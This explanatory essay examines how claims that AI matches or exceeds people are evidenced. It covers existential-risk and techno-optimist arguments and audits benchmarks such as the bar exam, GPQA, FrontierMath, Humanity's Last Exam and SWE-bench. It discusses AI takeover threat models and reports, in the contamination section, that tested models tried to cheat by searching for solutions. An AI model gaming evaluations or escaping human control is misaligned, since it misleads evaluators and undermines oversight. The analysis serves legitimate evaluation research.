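# Evidence Standards for Comparing AI Capabilities with Human Capabilities

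## The claim that AI matches or exceeds people, and the two arguments that use it

A comparison of AI and human capabilities is a claim that an AI system performs a set of tasks as well as, better than or worse than a group of people. These claims go back at least to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. Developers, investors, philosophers and governments now make such claims about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

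Two larger arguments rely on comparisons between AI and human capabilities. One is that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The other is techno-optimism, the view that rapid technical progress, here in AI, will on balance bring great benefit and that nobody should hold it back. Both arguments use the capability premise, which is the claim that AI systems match or exceed people at some set of tasks, or soon will.

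### The parts of a comparison

"AI is now better than doctors" is neither true nor false until someone specifies five things. The first is the reference group, the people AI is compared with, who might be average adults, working professionals or the best in the field. The second is the tasks. The third is the conditions, which include the time allowed, the tools on each side and the harness (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts). The fourth is reliability, because a system that succeeds once in ten attempts and one that succeeds nine times in ten can both be said to "do" a task. The fifth is how much money and time the work takes.

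In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI systems "have become capable of doing tasks that take humans several hours". The extract that skybrian posted as *Dario Amodei — The Adolescence of Technology* then gives the measurement behind this claim. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had assessed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four human hours of work with 50% reliability. This roughly means that Claude Opus 4.5, working in a harness without human help, completes about half of the METR tasks that take a skilled person about four hours. Most of METR's tasks are in software.

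The claim now specifies the people, tasks, conditions and reliability, but still not the cost. Four hours is how long the task takes a person. Amodei does not say how often people succeed at the same tasks, so his sentence does not amount to a claim that the model matches them.

A system can exceed people on average without exceeding them on every task. Let p(t) be the chance that the system completes task t, and q(t) the chance that a member of the reference group does. The system exceeds people on average when the mean of p(t) − q(t) over the task set is above zero, and on every task only when p(t) is larger than q(t) for each t. Suppose a system always succeeds at eight tasks out of ten and never at the other two, while people succeed 70% of the time at each task. The system has the higher average, 0.8 to 0.7, but does worse than people on two of the tasks. An argument in which a long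 plan has to succeed at every step requires the system to exceed people on every task.

Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A benchmark score can be compared with human performance only when there is a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. How much the comparison shows also depends on the test's construct validity and external validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a bar exam might test legal recall more than legal judgement. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the study. For example, a result from tidy written cases might not hold on a hospital ward with missing records. Both kinds of validity bear on the difference between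 performance, what a system does on a particular occasion, and competence, the underlying ability that the occasion may reveal or hide.

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that many authors define AI by comparing it with human capabilities. The papers tended to cite contests in games such as chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as measures of what AI can do. The review cites critics who call this an inductive fallacy because it infers general ability from performance in one domain. The search, run in September 2024, excluded books and blogs, where much of the argument appears, so the finding describes only the academic part of the debate.

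### The argument that AI threatens human survival

Stripped down, the argument has four premises.

1. Developers build AI systems that exceed people. (This is the capability premise.)
2. Those systems pursue goals.
3. Their goals conflict with human interests so sharply that a future shaped by them would be disastrous for people.
4. People cannot stop them.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reconstructed the argument to look for holes in it. By "superhuman" she means somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Her version argues for what would follow if such systems were built. Any given system would probably be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable and training may produce it unintentionally. The outcomes it pursued would probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, because nobody knows how to give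 a system the goals they have in mind. A number of such systems together could take control. They might do so quickly, through exceptional skill at technology design and scheming or through a cycle of self-improvement, or slowly, by accumulating power and resources.

This argument depends on two comparisons between AI and people, each with a different reference group. Grace's definition of superhuman compares a system with the best individual person. In the premise that people cannot stop the systems, the comparison is with organised humanity, meaning governments, armies, companies and the knowledge they all draw on. A model that outscores the leading expert in a field may still be much less capable than the institutions in which that expert works. Evidence that it outscores the expert therefore supports the capability premise but adds little support for the premise that people cannot stop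 it.

The well-known versions of the argument compare AI with different groups of people. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a machine better than human engineers at redesigning itself would set off a runaway series of improvements, an "intelligence explosion". His argument compares AI only with the people who design it, a small profession. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe as an attempt to show how an all-powerful AI agent might emerge, behave and threaten humanity. Such an agent would have to exceed organised humanity. Fisher and Severini note that in earlier work Bostrom made a transformation on this scale depend on present technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, both of which he thought likely but not guaranteed.

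Two publications renewed the argument in 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives around that year. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, is hostile to both, but his comparison of them is useful. He finds the same chain in each, from intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment (goals that diverge from those the makers intended). He reads *AI 2027* as speculative extrapolation and the book as a philosophical argument that presents the outcome as a certainty. A scenario that depends on an intelligence explosion has to show, early on, that AI matches the research staff of a leading AI company, because it automates their work. Yudkowsky and Soares have to show far greater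 capability, because an AI that kills everyone must defeat every organised defence.

Academic authors also differ on how capable a superintelligence must be. Among the papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed, Torres describes it as a system that could significantly outperform every possible human in all cognitive domains. Dung requires superiority only in some strategically important domains, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and science, plus notable competence in many others. Dung's definition is much easier to test because it lists specific domains.

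The requirement may be weaker still. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that people can lose control of AI that does not surpass them across all cognitive domains, if they deploy it widely enough or connect it to consequential decisions. They write the problem as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI(t) stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control(t) for the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, constrain and interrupt what those systems do. They concede that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the formula is shorthand, and even a widening gap between them would not prove that control is inadequate. The formula matters to anyone collecting human baselines because it does not include the performance of individual experts, and the gap could widen while AI remained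 below experts in many fields.

Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish between extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent loss of human influence over the future, which other writers conflate. On routes that involve a catastrophe, an initial failure has to cause real harm, spread widely, persist despite attempts to intervene, and then prevent recovery. Each step needs its own evidence, and even an excellent result on a cognitive task provides at most some of the evidence for one of them.

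### The argument that AI will bring abundance

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and cofounder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He calls AI a "philosopher's stone" that can cure illnesses and stop pandemics (Jones, 2023, in *Fortune*). Miessler, in *Extracted Wisdom*, lists the manifesto's beliefs, including that intelligence is the ultimate engine of progress, that AI is a universal problem solver, and that technology and markets together create a perpetual engine of growth and abundance. Andreessen entirely rejects the fear that technology will turn on its makers, according to *Fortune* (2023). His case can be arranged as the following premises.

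1. Progress depends above all on intelligence.
2. AI supplies intelligence at or above the human level, or in far greater quantity. (This is the capability premise.)
3. Markets turn that intelligence into cures, cheaper goods and growth.
4. The harms are small beside the benefits, so slowing AI down costs more than it saves.

The phrase "universal problem solver" does not specify a reference group, a list of tasks or a date. For AI to cure, on its own, a disease that medicine has been unable to cure, it would have to outperform medical research as a whole, so the comparison is with organised humanity. On a more modest reading, AI need not outperform anyone, and researchers who have it only need to get further than researchers who do not. That is still a substantial claim, and experimenters can test it by comparing the two groups.

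Amodei is far more exact. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he described the benefits of what he calls "powerful AI", a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. This definition specifies the fields and makes the best expert the reference group. He also predicts that by about 2027, computing clusters will be able to run millions of copies of the model at superhuman speed, which Fortune (2026) summarised as a "country" with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. This changes the reference group from one expert to very large organisations of experts. It also assumes that millions of copies would divide up work and correct each other's mistakes at least as well as human institutions do, which no test of a single model can check.

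Amodei uses the same definition of powerful AI to support both his hopes and his fears. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeats it and says that this is the level of AI that raises civilisational concerns for him. Strong evidence against powerful AI would therefore undercut both, while evidence for it would not show which to expect.

Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, complain that AI enthusiasts and pessimists alike take artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a given. The term means AI with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability, though definitions vary enough that some people say it has already arrived. Fisher and Severini make a similar point more mildly. They say the question of whether AGI will transform society comes before the question of whether the transformation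 will help or harm. They call people who expect the transformation "transformationalists", whether hopeful or frightened, and people who doubt it "skeptics".

Andreessen and Amodei are on the same side of that division as *AI 2027*. Skeptics offer a different reassurance from Andreessen's. They argue that AI is far less capable than people, and that a machine that cannot do a week's office work is very unlikely to take over a country. The two reassurances contradict each other when they concern the same tasks at the same date. If AI is harmless because it cannot do original science, it also will not find the cures that scientists have missed. Someone can hold both only by separating the tasks, perhaps by claiming that AI will excel at finding drugs and fail at long covert planning, and each claim then needs its own evidence. People with a low estimate of AI's abilities are not necessarily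 optimists. El Louadi calls current models narrow, statistically trained artefacts, yet he is alarmed about lost jobs and about a handful of firms that control most of the computing power.

### Capability, power and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, challenge an inference that the two arguments tend to leave unstated, from what AI can do to what it changes. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call AI "normal" because they think it will spread the way other powerful technologies do. Narayanan still expects it to be as transformative as electricity or the internet, according to the magazine Prospect.

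*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the thesis that a long causal chain links gains in capability to effects on society, and that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, which may be long after developers build it. Narayanan's slides, titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the chain into four stages: methods and capabilities (language models), products (an AI code editor), early adoption (individuals who make simple apps with AI) and adaptation (extreme personalisation). Each stage has its own speed limit. The later stages depend on organisations and laws that change only when many people act together. The guide's example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks are plain to everyone. Tests that compare models with people concern the beginning of the chain, and according to Narayanan's slides,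 evaluating a model does not show whether products are useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about safety. Their opponents think a more capable model becomes more powerful more or less automatically, and that the open question is whether people can control it. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that capability brings power, which dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, takes to be the heart of the disagreement. They think safety depends on institutions, incentives and regulation. They also argue that people can control AI without first aligning its goals with human goals, and that this kind of control does not seem particularly hard. That last claim is bold, and comparing AI with a human baseline does not test it.

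Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that a human baseline can test. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that evolution on the African savanna never selected for accuracy in forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think that people are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that by human ability they meant what people can do with training, data and tools, including AI, rather than their biological limits. They argue that a good team with these resources already achieves nearly all the accuracy that the evidence allows.

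Alexander compares AI with a human brain, while Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with a trained, equipped team. A contest between AI and unaided individuals would therefore not test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

A reply titled *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. That is logically right, because a technology can spread slowly and still have unprecedented effects. But it does not justify inferring from a high test score that the consequences will come soon. Narayanan and Kapoor's own position is hard to test, however. They say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change a reader's view much, so most evidence about capabilities cannot count against their position. A record of fast diffusion could, and they accept that their claims about barriers would be much harder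 to defend if AI crossed the thresholds for real-world impact.

### Objections to the capability premise

Grace's main objection is to the step from outperforming one person to outperforming humanity. She argues that people are powerful mostly because they share and accumulate discoveries. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American of this century who can get drinks from across the oceans. Very little of Bob's advantage comes from his own intellect. Grace therefore does not expect a system somewhat smarter than a person to achieve what a society achieves. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the famously brilliant John von Neumann working on it. Grace allows an exception where success depends on a few exceptional people. If the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty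 nine and nobody can solve a ten, the first AI that solves a ten has surpassed all of humanity, even though it is only slightly better than the best person.

Grace supplies part of the reply herself. AI systems are probably better than people at absorbing written knowledge and at coordinating, so they may compete just as well on this account of human power as on the usual one. But they could lack standing, because people can withhold money, legal rights, jobs and votes. Amodei's "country" is a different kind of reply, in which one genius is too few and so there are 50 million. Grace treats the amount of new cognitive labour as an empirical question that the basic argument does not address. She writes that systems that in total slightly exceed von Neumann probably cannot take over the world, and that systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably can. Nearly all the interesting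 cases lie in between, and testing one model against one expert does not show where in that range a case falls.

Her next objection is that the human reference group changes over time. An AI system that made art in 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022, who had image generators. On the other hand, an autonomous system might have abilities that nobody can package as a tool, it can consider the final goal at every step, and it does not have to stop to use a tool. Grace thinks the last advantage matters mainly in quick, small tasks and little in large decisions, where a person has time to use a tool. If she is right, baselines from people without AI tools become less informative every year.

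Some tasks also have little headroom, or room for improvement above the human level. No machine can win at noughts and crosses more often than the best people do, and chaos limits any weather forecast. Grace guesses that plenty of headroom remains elsewhere, but even there the more intelligent side might not win. She cites a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, an advantage that falls far short of domination. The obvious objection is that people differ too little in intelligence for such figures to show what a far larger difference would do. Grace doubts this because human ability often spans a wide range. In chess, machines reached amateur level in the 1950s and world-champion level only in 1997. The objection still has some force, since chess measures how far apart players are but gives little evidence of what a much cleverer party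 could do with money, allies and weapons. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

El Louadi relies on the historical record. Sixty years after Good, he writes, nobody has observed sustained recursive self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or misalignment that resists correction. Human researchers devised every major architectural advance from 2023 to 2025. Progress followed smooth scaling laws, which relate a model's error to computing power and data, and he finds no point at which it began to accelerate on its own.

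Two of his exhibits are weaker than they look. In the first, he plots an "observed" line of falling error with no break in it, but he calculated that line by applying a scaling law to the growth of computing power, so it could not have shown a departure from the law. In the second, he compares a rise in annual research spending, from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, with shrinking yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The gains were 16.1 points in 2021 and 3.6 in 2025, but scores cannot go above 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top, whatever is happening to their abilities.

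His central point still holds for the period he describes, but his record stops in November 2025, and a claim that nobody has yet seen something needs checking again with each generation of systems. How much the absence should count depends on what the believers predicted. By Bayes' rule, seeing no sign multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by the chance of seeing no sign if it is true, divided by the chance of seeing no sign if it is false. Suppose the chance of seeing no sign by late 2025 was 90% if an intelligence explosion is coming and 100% if it is not. The absence then cuts the odds of an explosion by a tenth. If believers had instead expected clear signs by that date with 90% probability, it would cut the odds by nine tenths. Bareis and colleagues report that Yudkowsky expects clear evidence of AGI only within about two years of its arrival, so the absence of signs so far is weak evidence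 against his view, which is also hard to test in advance.

### Which disagreements a comparison could settle

Some of these disputes would end, or at least narrow, if researchers made the right comparison between AI systems and people. Others are about goals, control or adoption, and even a perfect human baseline would not help settle them.

| Disagreement | Could a comparison with people settle it? | Other evidence needed |
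|---|---|---|
| Whether a system exceeds the best expert at named tasks | Yes, with matched conditions and a human baseline | None, for those tasks |
| Whether AI outperforms trained, equipped teams at political forecasting (Alexander against Narayanan and Kapoor) | Yes, if both sides answer the same questions | Agreement on which tools the teams may use |
| Whether autonomous AI exceeds people who have AI tools (Grace) | Yes, if the people get the tools | Repeat tests as the tools improve |
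| Whether millions of copies equal organised institutions (Amodei) | In part, by setting groups of AI agents against groups of people | Results from long projects outside the laboratory |
| Whether AI can drive its own improvement (Good, El Louadi) | In part, by comparison with AI researchers | Records of how fast each round of improvement leads to the next |
| Whether AI systems pursue goals, and whether those conflict with human ones | No | Studies of how training shapes behaviour |
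| Whether people can keep control (Sienicki and Sienicki, Narayanan and Kapoor) | Only in part | Evidence about access, safeguards and institutions |
| How soon AI changes the economy | No | Records of adoption and output |

Persuasion belongs in two of these rows. It is a skill like any other, and trained persuaders provide a human baseline for it. But Grace describes a world in which AI systems own no property and don't vote, and the constant danger is that they talk people into handing over power. In that world, the result of a persuasion contest would also be evidence about control.

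## Exams and question benchmarks scored against people

Researchers support "human-level" claims on question benchmarks by comparing the share of questions a model gets right with either a human baseline or the distribution of scores on a real exam. Exam comparisons usually give a percentile, the percentage of test-takers who scored lower. Whoever reports the result chooses the comparison group, and the same score can rank near the top of one group and in the middle of another.

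### The bar exam

OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in March 2023 with results on about thirty exams written for people. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing test for US lawyers, which put it in the top 10% of test-takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, in the bottom 10%. OpenAI claimed human-level performance on most of the exams but said GPT-4 was less capable than people in many real-world scenarios.

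GPT-4's other results were very uneven. It reached about the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, but only between the 8th and 22nd in AP English Literature, an exam school pupils take for college credit. On Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers, it was below the 5th. The comparison group also changes from exam to exam. People who program competitively for fun are much better at programming than typical teenagers are at literature.

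In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) looked for the basis of GPT-4's widely reported 90th-percentile result on the bar exam and found no documentation for it in OpenAI's report. The figure roughly matches a chart of scores from the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and February scores are lower, with a median of about 264 compared with 282 in July. Martínez recalculated GPT-4's percentile against other groups of test-takers, and separately for the two halves of the exam, 200 multiple-choice questions and a set of essays and practical writing tasks.

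| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

No distribution exists in public for the last two groups, so Martínez built one. He assumed that scores follow a normal curve, derived a mean of 287.6 for first-timers from official data, and got the standard deviation from

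σ = (x − μ) / z

where x is the pass mark in New York, μ is the mean, and z is the point on the standard normal curve that matches the share of people who fail. On the resulting curve, 31% of first-timers score below 270, the commonest pass mark, and 62% score below GPT-4. Among those who pass, GPT-4 therefore beats (0.62 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31), or 45%. Martínez gives 48% in his abstract, but the arithmetic supports the 45% in his tables.

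He also checked the score. On the multiple-choice half, GPT-4 got 75.6% right in his rerun, close to the original 75.7%. The essay score is less reliable. The lawyers who marked GPT-4's essays reported no official rubric and no training as bar examiners, and at first they did not mark blind. They compared the essays with sample "good" answers from Maryland, and it is unclear what marks those answers had received. If the true essay score were nine points lower, GPT-4's essays would drop from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time test takers.

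The instructions given to the model also affected its score. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when it was simply asked to answer them, and 79.5% when it was given tailored instructions and worked examples. Those scores correspond to the 48th and 82nd percentiles among people who passed.

VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the original simulation reject Martínez's conclusion. Their main claim, that GPT-4 passes, is reasonably secure because its score of 298 is 28 points above the usual pass mark. But a claim that AI matches lawyers needs to compare it with the people who passed, preferably on the essays, which resemble legal work more than multiple-choice questions do. GPT-4 is at the 15th percentile in that comparison. Even this may slightly overstate GPT-4's relative performance, because candidates gain almost nothing by scoring above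 the pass mark and so have no reason to try.

### Expert scores on MMLU and GPQA

GPT-4 also scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. Developers usually compare such scores with an "expert" figure of 89.8%, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who published MMLU in 2020, estimated without giving the test to a group of experts. Some of the questions came from real exams, and for these they used the marks of people at the 95th percentile. Where they had no such marks, they made an educated guess. The people they did test were crowdworkers, who scored 34.5%. In December 2023, Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model had outperformed human experts on MMLU with a score of 90.0%, which was 0.2 points above the estimate.

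GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is better in this respect. David Rein and colleagues, who released it in 2023, had two experts and three skilled people from other fields attempt each question. The experts all held or were working towards a PhD in the field, and the people from other fields could use the web freely. The experts got 65% right, or 74% after Rein and colleagues set aside clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards. The people from other fields got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing.

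Developers mostly report results on Diamond, a subset of 198 GPQA questions. Experts scored about 81% on it, but that score is inflated because Rein and colleagues built the subset mainly from questions that both of the experts who tested them had answered correctly. In 2024 OpenAI recruited PhD holders to answer Diamond questions and reported that they scored 69.7%, without saying how many took part. Its o1 model scored about 78%, which is above OpenAI's expert baseline but below the original one. Models have since passed both baselines, and Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

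### Average teams and pooled teams on FrontierMath

Even when researchers test people on the actual questions, they have to decide how to combine the answers. FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems made by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In 2025, Epoch AI ran a competition at MIT to get a human baseline, and its *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* gives the results. About forty people, including exceptional undergraduates and specialists, competed in eight teams of four or five. They had four and a half hours for 23 problems and could use the internet but not generative AI.

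The average team solved 19% of the problems, and OpenAI's o4-mini-medium solved 22%. The teams together solved 35%, counting a problem as solved if at least one team got it.

The model therefore beat the average team and lost to the teams combined. Epoch AI thinks neither baseline is quite fair. No team had specialists in all four of the advanced subjects, so the average is probably too low for a well-staffed team. Pooling gives people up to eight attempts at a problem, while the model gets only one, so 35% is too high. Epoch AI puts the human baseline for this competition at 20–30%. The sample is also tiny. One problem is worth 4.3 points, so the model's lead over the average team was less than one problem.

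Epoch AI then tried to estimate what people would score on the full benchmark, which had a smaller share of research-level problems than the competition. Reweighting by difficulty raised the average team's score to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. But the same correction predicts about 37% for o4-mini-medium, which scored 19% on the full benchmark. If the correction inflates the human scores by the same proportion, the actual figures would be roughly 15% and 27%. Epoch AI acknowledged its doubts about the method but still called 30–50% the most informative baseline, which seems to overstate human performance.

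Researchers can also pool attempts by AI. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, written when GPT-5 was current, counted every problem solved in any of more than 120 runs across several models, and estimated that the total would level off below 70% of the benchmark. A comparison of capabilities should pool attempts by both people and AI, or by neither.

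Epoch AI had expected AI to exceed 30–50% unambiguously by the end of 2025, which was slightly too early. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had 40.7% on the benchmark's main three tiers in December 2025. Models scored far higher in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI in math* ranks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on mathematics benchmarks. The Chinese news site QbitAI reported in September 2026, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that Astra scored 97.6% on the 43 problems of Tier 4, the hardest level. In July 2025, the best model had solved about 5% of an earlier version of that tier. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer separate the best systems.

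The MIT teams never attempted Tier 4, so that competition provides no human baseline for Astra's score. But those teams together scored only 35% on an easier set, so Astra almost certainly beats teams like them within a few hours. The test can't show that Astra beats mathematicians as a profession, because mathematicians wrote the problems and supplied the answers.

A percentage also doesn't convert easily into a rank among mathematicians. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* makes this point about an earlier model, o3-mini-high, which did almost as well on the hardest problems then in the benchmark as it did on average. The post attributes this to a similar share of problems at each level happening to need few ideas. That was a good reason to distrust a score of 28%, but it is a weaker reason to distrust 97.6%, because a model with that score has solved almost all the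 problems.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts. One example in the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) asks how many paired tendons a particular bone supports in a hummingbird. HLE's makers tested every question on leading AI models and discarded those the models could answer. According to The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"*, contributors submitted 70,000 questions, 13,000 were too hard for the models, and human reviewers cut these to the 3,000 in the first version.

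This procedure makes a low score almost inevitable. Suppose a model can answer 81 questions out of 100, and experts, each working in their own field, can answer 70. If the 81 are removed and the experts find the remaining 19 about as hard as the others, the experts still score 70% and the model scores zero, although it did better on the original set. HLE therefore measures the chance that a model answers a question correctly given that earlier models failed it. The example is close to the real proportion, since the models could answer about four-fifths of the questions experts submitted. That fraction is also weak evidence of the models' general standing, because contributors presumably submitted many easy drafts before finding a hard question. The same project could have been reported as "AI answers 81% of experts' questions" or "AI fails 90% of experts' questions".

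When the exam launched, OpenAI's o1 had the best score, 8.3%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). By 12 February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4%. Live Science puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields. The last two figures describe different tests, so they don't show that AI was about halfway to human level. The model answered questions from more than 100 fields, while each expert would have answered questions from only one. An ornithologist who got 90% of the bird questions and nothing else would have a total score close to zero. So 48.4% is far higher than any such expert could score alone, but much lower than a panel with a specialist for every question would score.

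*Humanity's Last Exam* claims fairly little for a high score. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes it as saying that such a score would demonstrate "expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions" and cutting-edge scientific knowledge. Even this claim needs qualifying, because the questions are ones that the models of 2024 got wrong, and some of those failures may have had a common cause, such as obscure facts that the models had not absorbed. A developer who fixes that cause gains many points at once. The rise from 8.3% to 48.4% shows that models improved a great deal where they had been weak, but it doesn't measure how much closer they came to human performance.

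### Leaked answers and faulty questions

All these comparisons assume that the model has not seen the answers and that the answer key is right. Audits in 2026 found serious problems with both assumptions in two leading benchmarks.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which lets the model answer from memory. OpenAI checked GPT-4 for contamination by running each exam again without the questions the model had seen in training and reporting the lower of the two scores. This is a sensible precaution, but it removes only the overlap that the developer detects.

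On SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real bugs in open-source software, and tests check the results. OpenAI curated it in 2024, and it became the standard coding benchmark, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* quotes the audit behind this decision, which found that every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for certain tasks. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the problem and its answer when given only a task's ID number.

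The audit also found material faults in 59.4% of the problems examined; their tests reject some correct solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems (27.6%), the ones that models often failed. That makes 82 faulty problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

Faulty tests and leaked answers make each other worse. A programmer, human or AI, who writes a correct fix without having seen the original can fail a faulty test, while a model that has memorised the original fix will pass it. A faulty benchmark therefore understates the ability of people who haven't seen the answers and overstates that of a model that has. A score much above 84% on SWE-bench Verified should raise the suspicion that the model has memorised fixes.

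OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after finding that about 30% of its tasks were also broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in the preceding eight months. Notes from the Circus also reports the UK AI Security Institute's finding that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat. Some searched the internet for solutions during the test, so keeping the questions out of training data is not enough to prevent cheating.

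FrontierMath had errors too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published in June 2026, announced a corrected version after a review addressed errors in 42% of all the benchmark's problems. Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, but the MIT competition used the old one. If the competition's 23 problems had errors at the same rate, about ten were faulty. Some errors may have been harmless, but they make an already rough human baseline less reliable.

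It also matters who paid for a benchmark. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, that both organisations kept this quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model, and that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. They call this a scandal, but they do not show that OpenAI broke its promise, and the verdict that such conduct "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation" goes further than their evidence. Still, a developer that pays for a test and then gets the top score on it should expect people to ask for a retest on problems it has never seen.

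### Whether an exam measures the same thing in a model

Examiners rely on the fact that human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can recall contract law and apply it in a timed essay can usually also read a client's letter, notice what is missing and remember the case next week. The bar exam doesn't need to test those last three abilities, because in people the tested skills are a fair guide to the untested ones. Nobody has established that the same holds for language models, even when the questions are sound and the model has never seen them. GPT-4 scored at the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE but at the 54th on the writing part. Martínez adds that people take the bar exam closed-book, while a model trained on an enormous body of text takes it more or less open-book.

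Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) make a more general objection in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They argue that any benchmark, however large, is a finite collection from a particular context, so it cannot represent general ability. They do not deny that benchmarks are useful for narrower purposes. The title comes from a *Sesame Street* story in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world and eventually reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

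The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* reports on a review of 445 language model benchmarks, which found that only 16% used statistical tests when comparing systems. Branford and Kraft note from the same review that more than half of the benchmarks either didn't define the ability they were meant to measure or used a contested definition.

The usual defense of benchmarks is that their scores predict something, whatever they measure. Marro and colleagues offer some evidence for this. They had eight models write mathematics questions for one another and challenge one another's answers. People ruled only on specific alleged errors that the automated judges could not settle. The resulting ranking correlated well with conventional benchmarks written by people, which would be surprising if those benchmarks tested only their own particular questions. However, the evidence covers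 only mathematics and compares models only with other models.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Statisticians teach that a test set should stay locked away. Machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and competed on them for years, which in theory should have produced models that were good only at the test. Hardt says benchmarks shouldn't have worked, "and, yet, they did". The deep learning revolution of the 2010s grew out of competition on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising images.

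Part of the explanation is that model rankings are more reliable than scores. *The emerging science of benchmarks*, an invited talk by Hardt (2024), covered the external validity of model rankings, among other subjects. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet by following the original procedure. Accuracy dropped by more than ten percentage points across the models they tested, but the order of the models hardly changed. A developer who had chosen the best model on the old test would still have chosen well, even though its score was too high.

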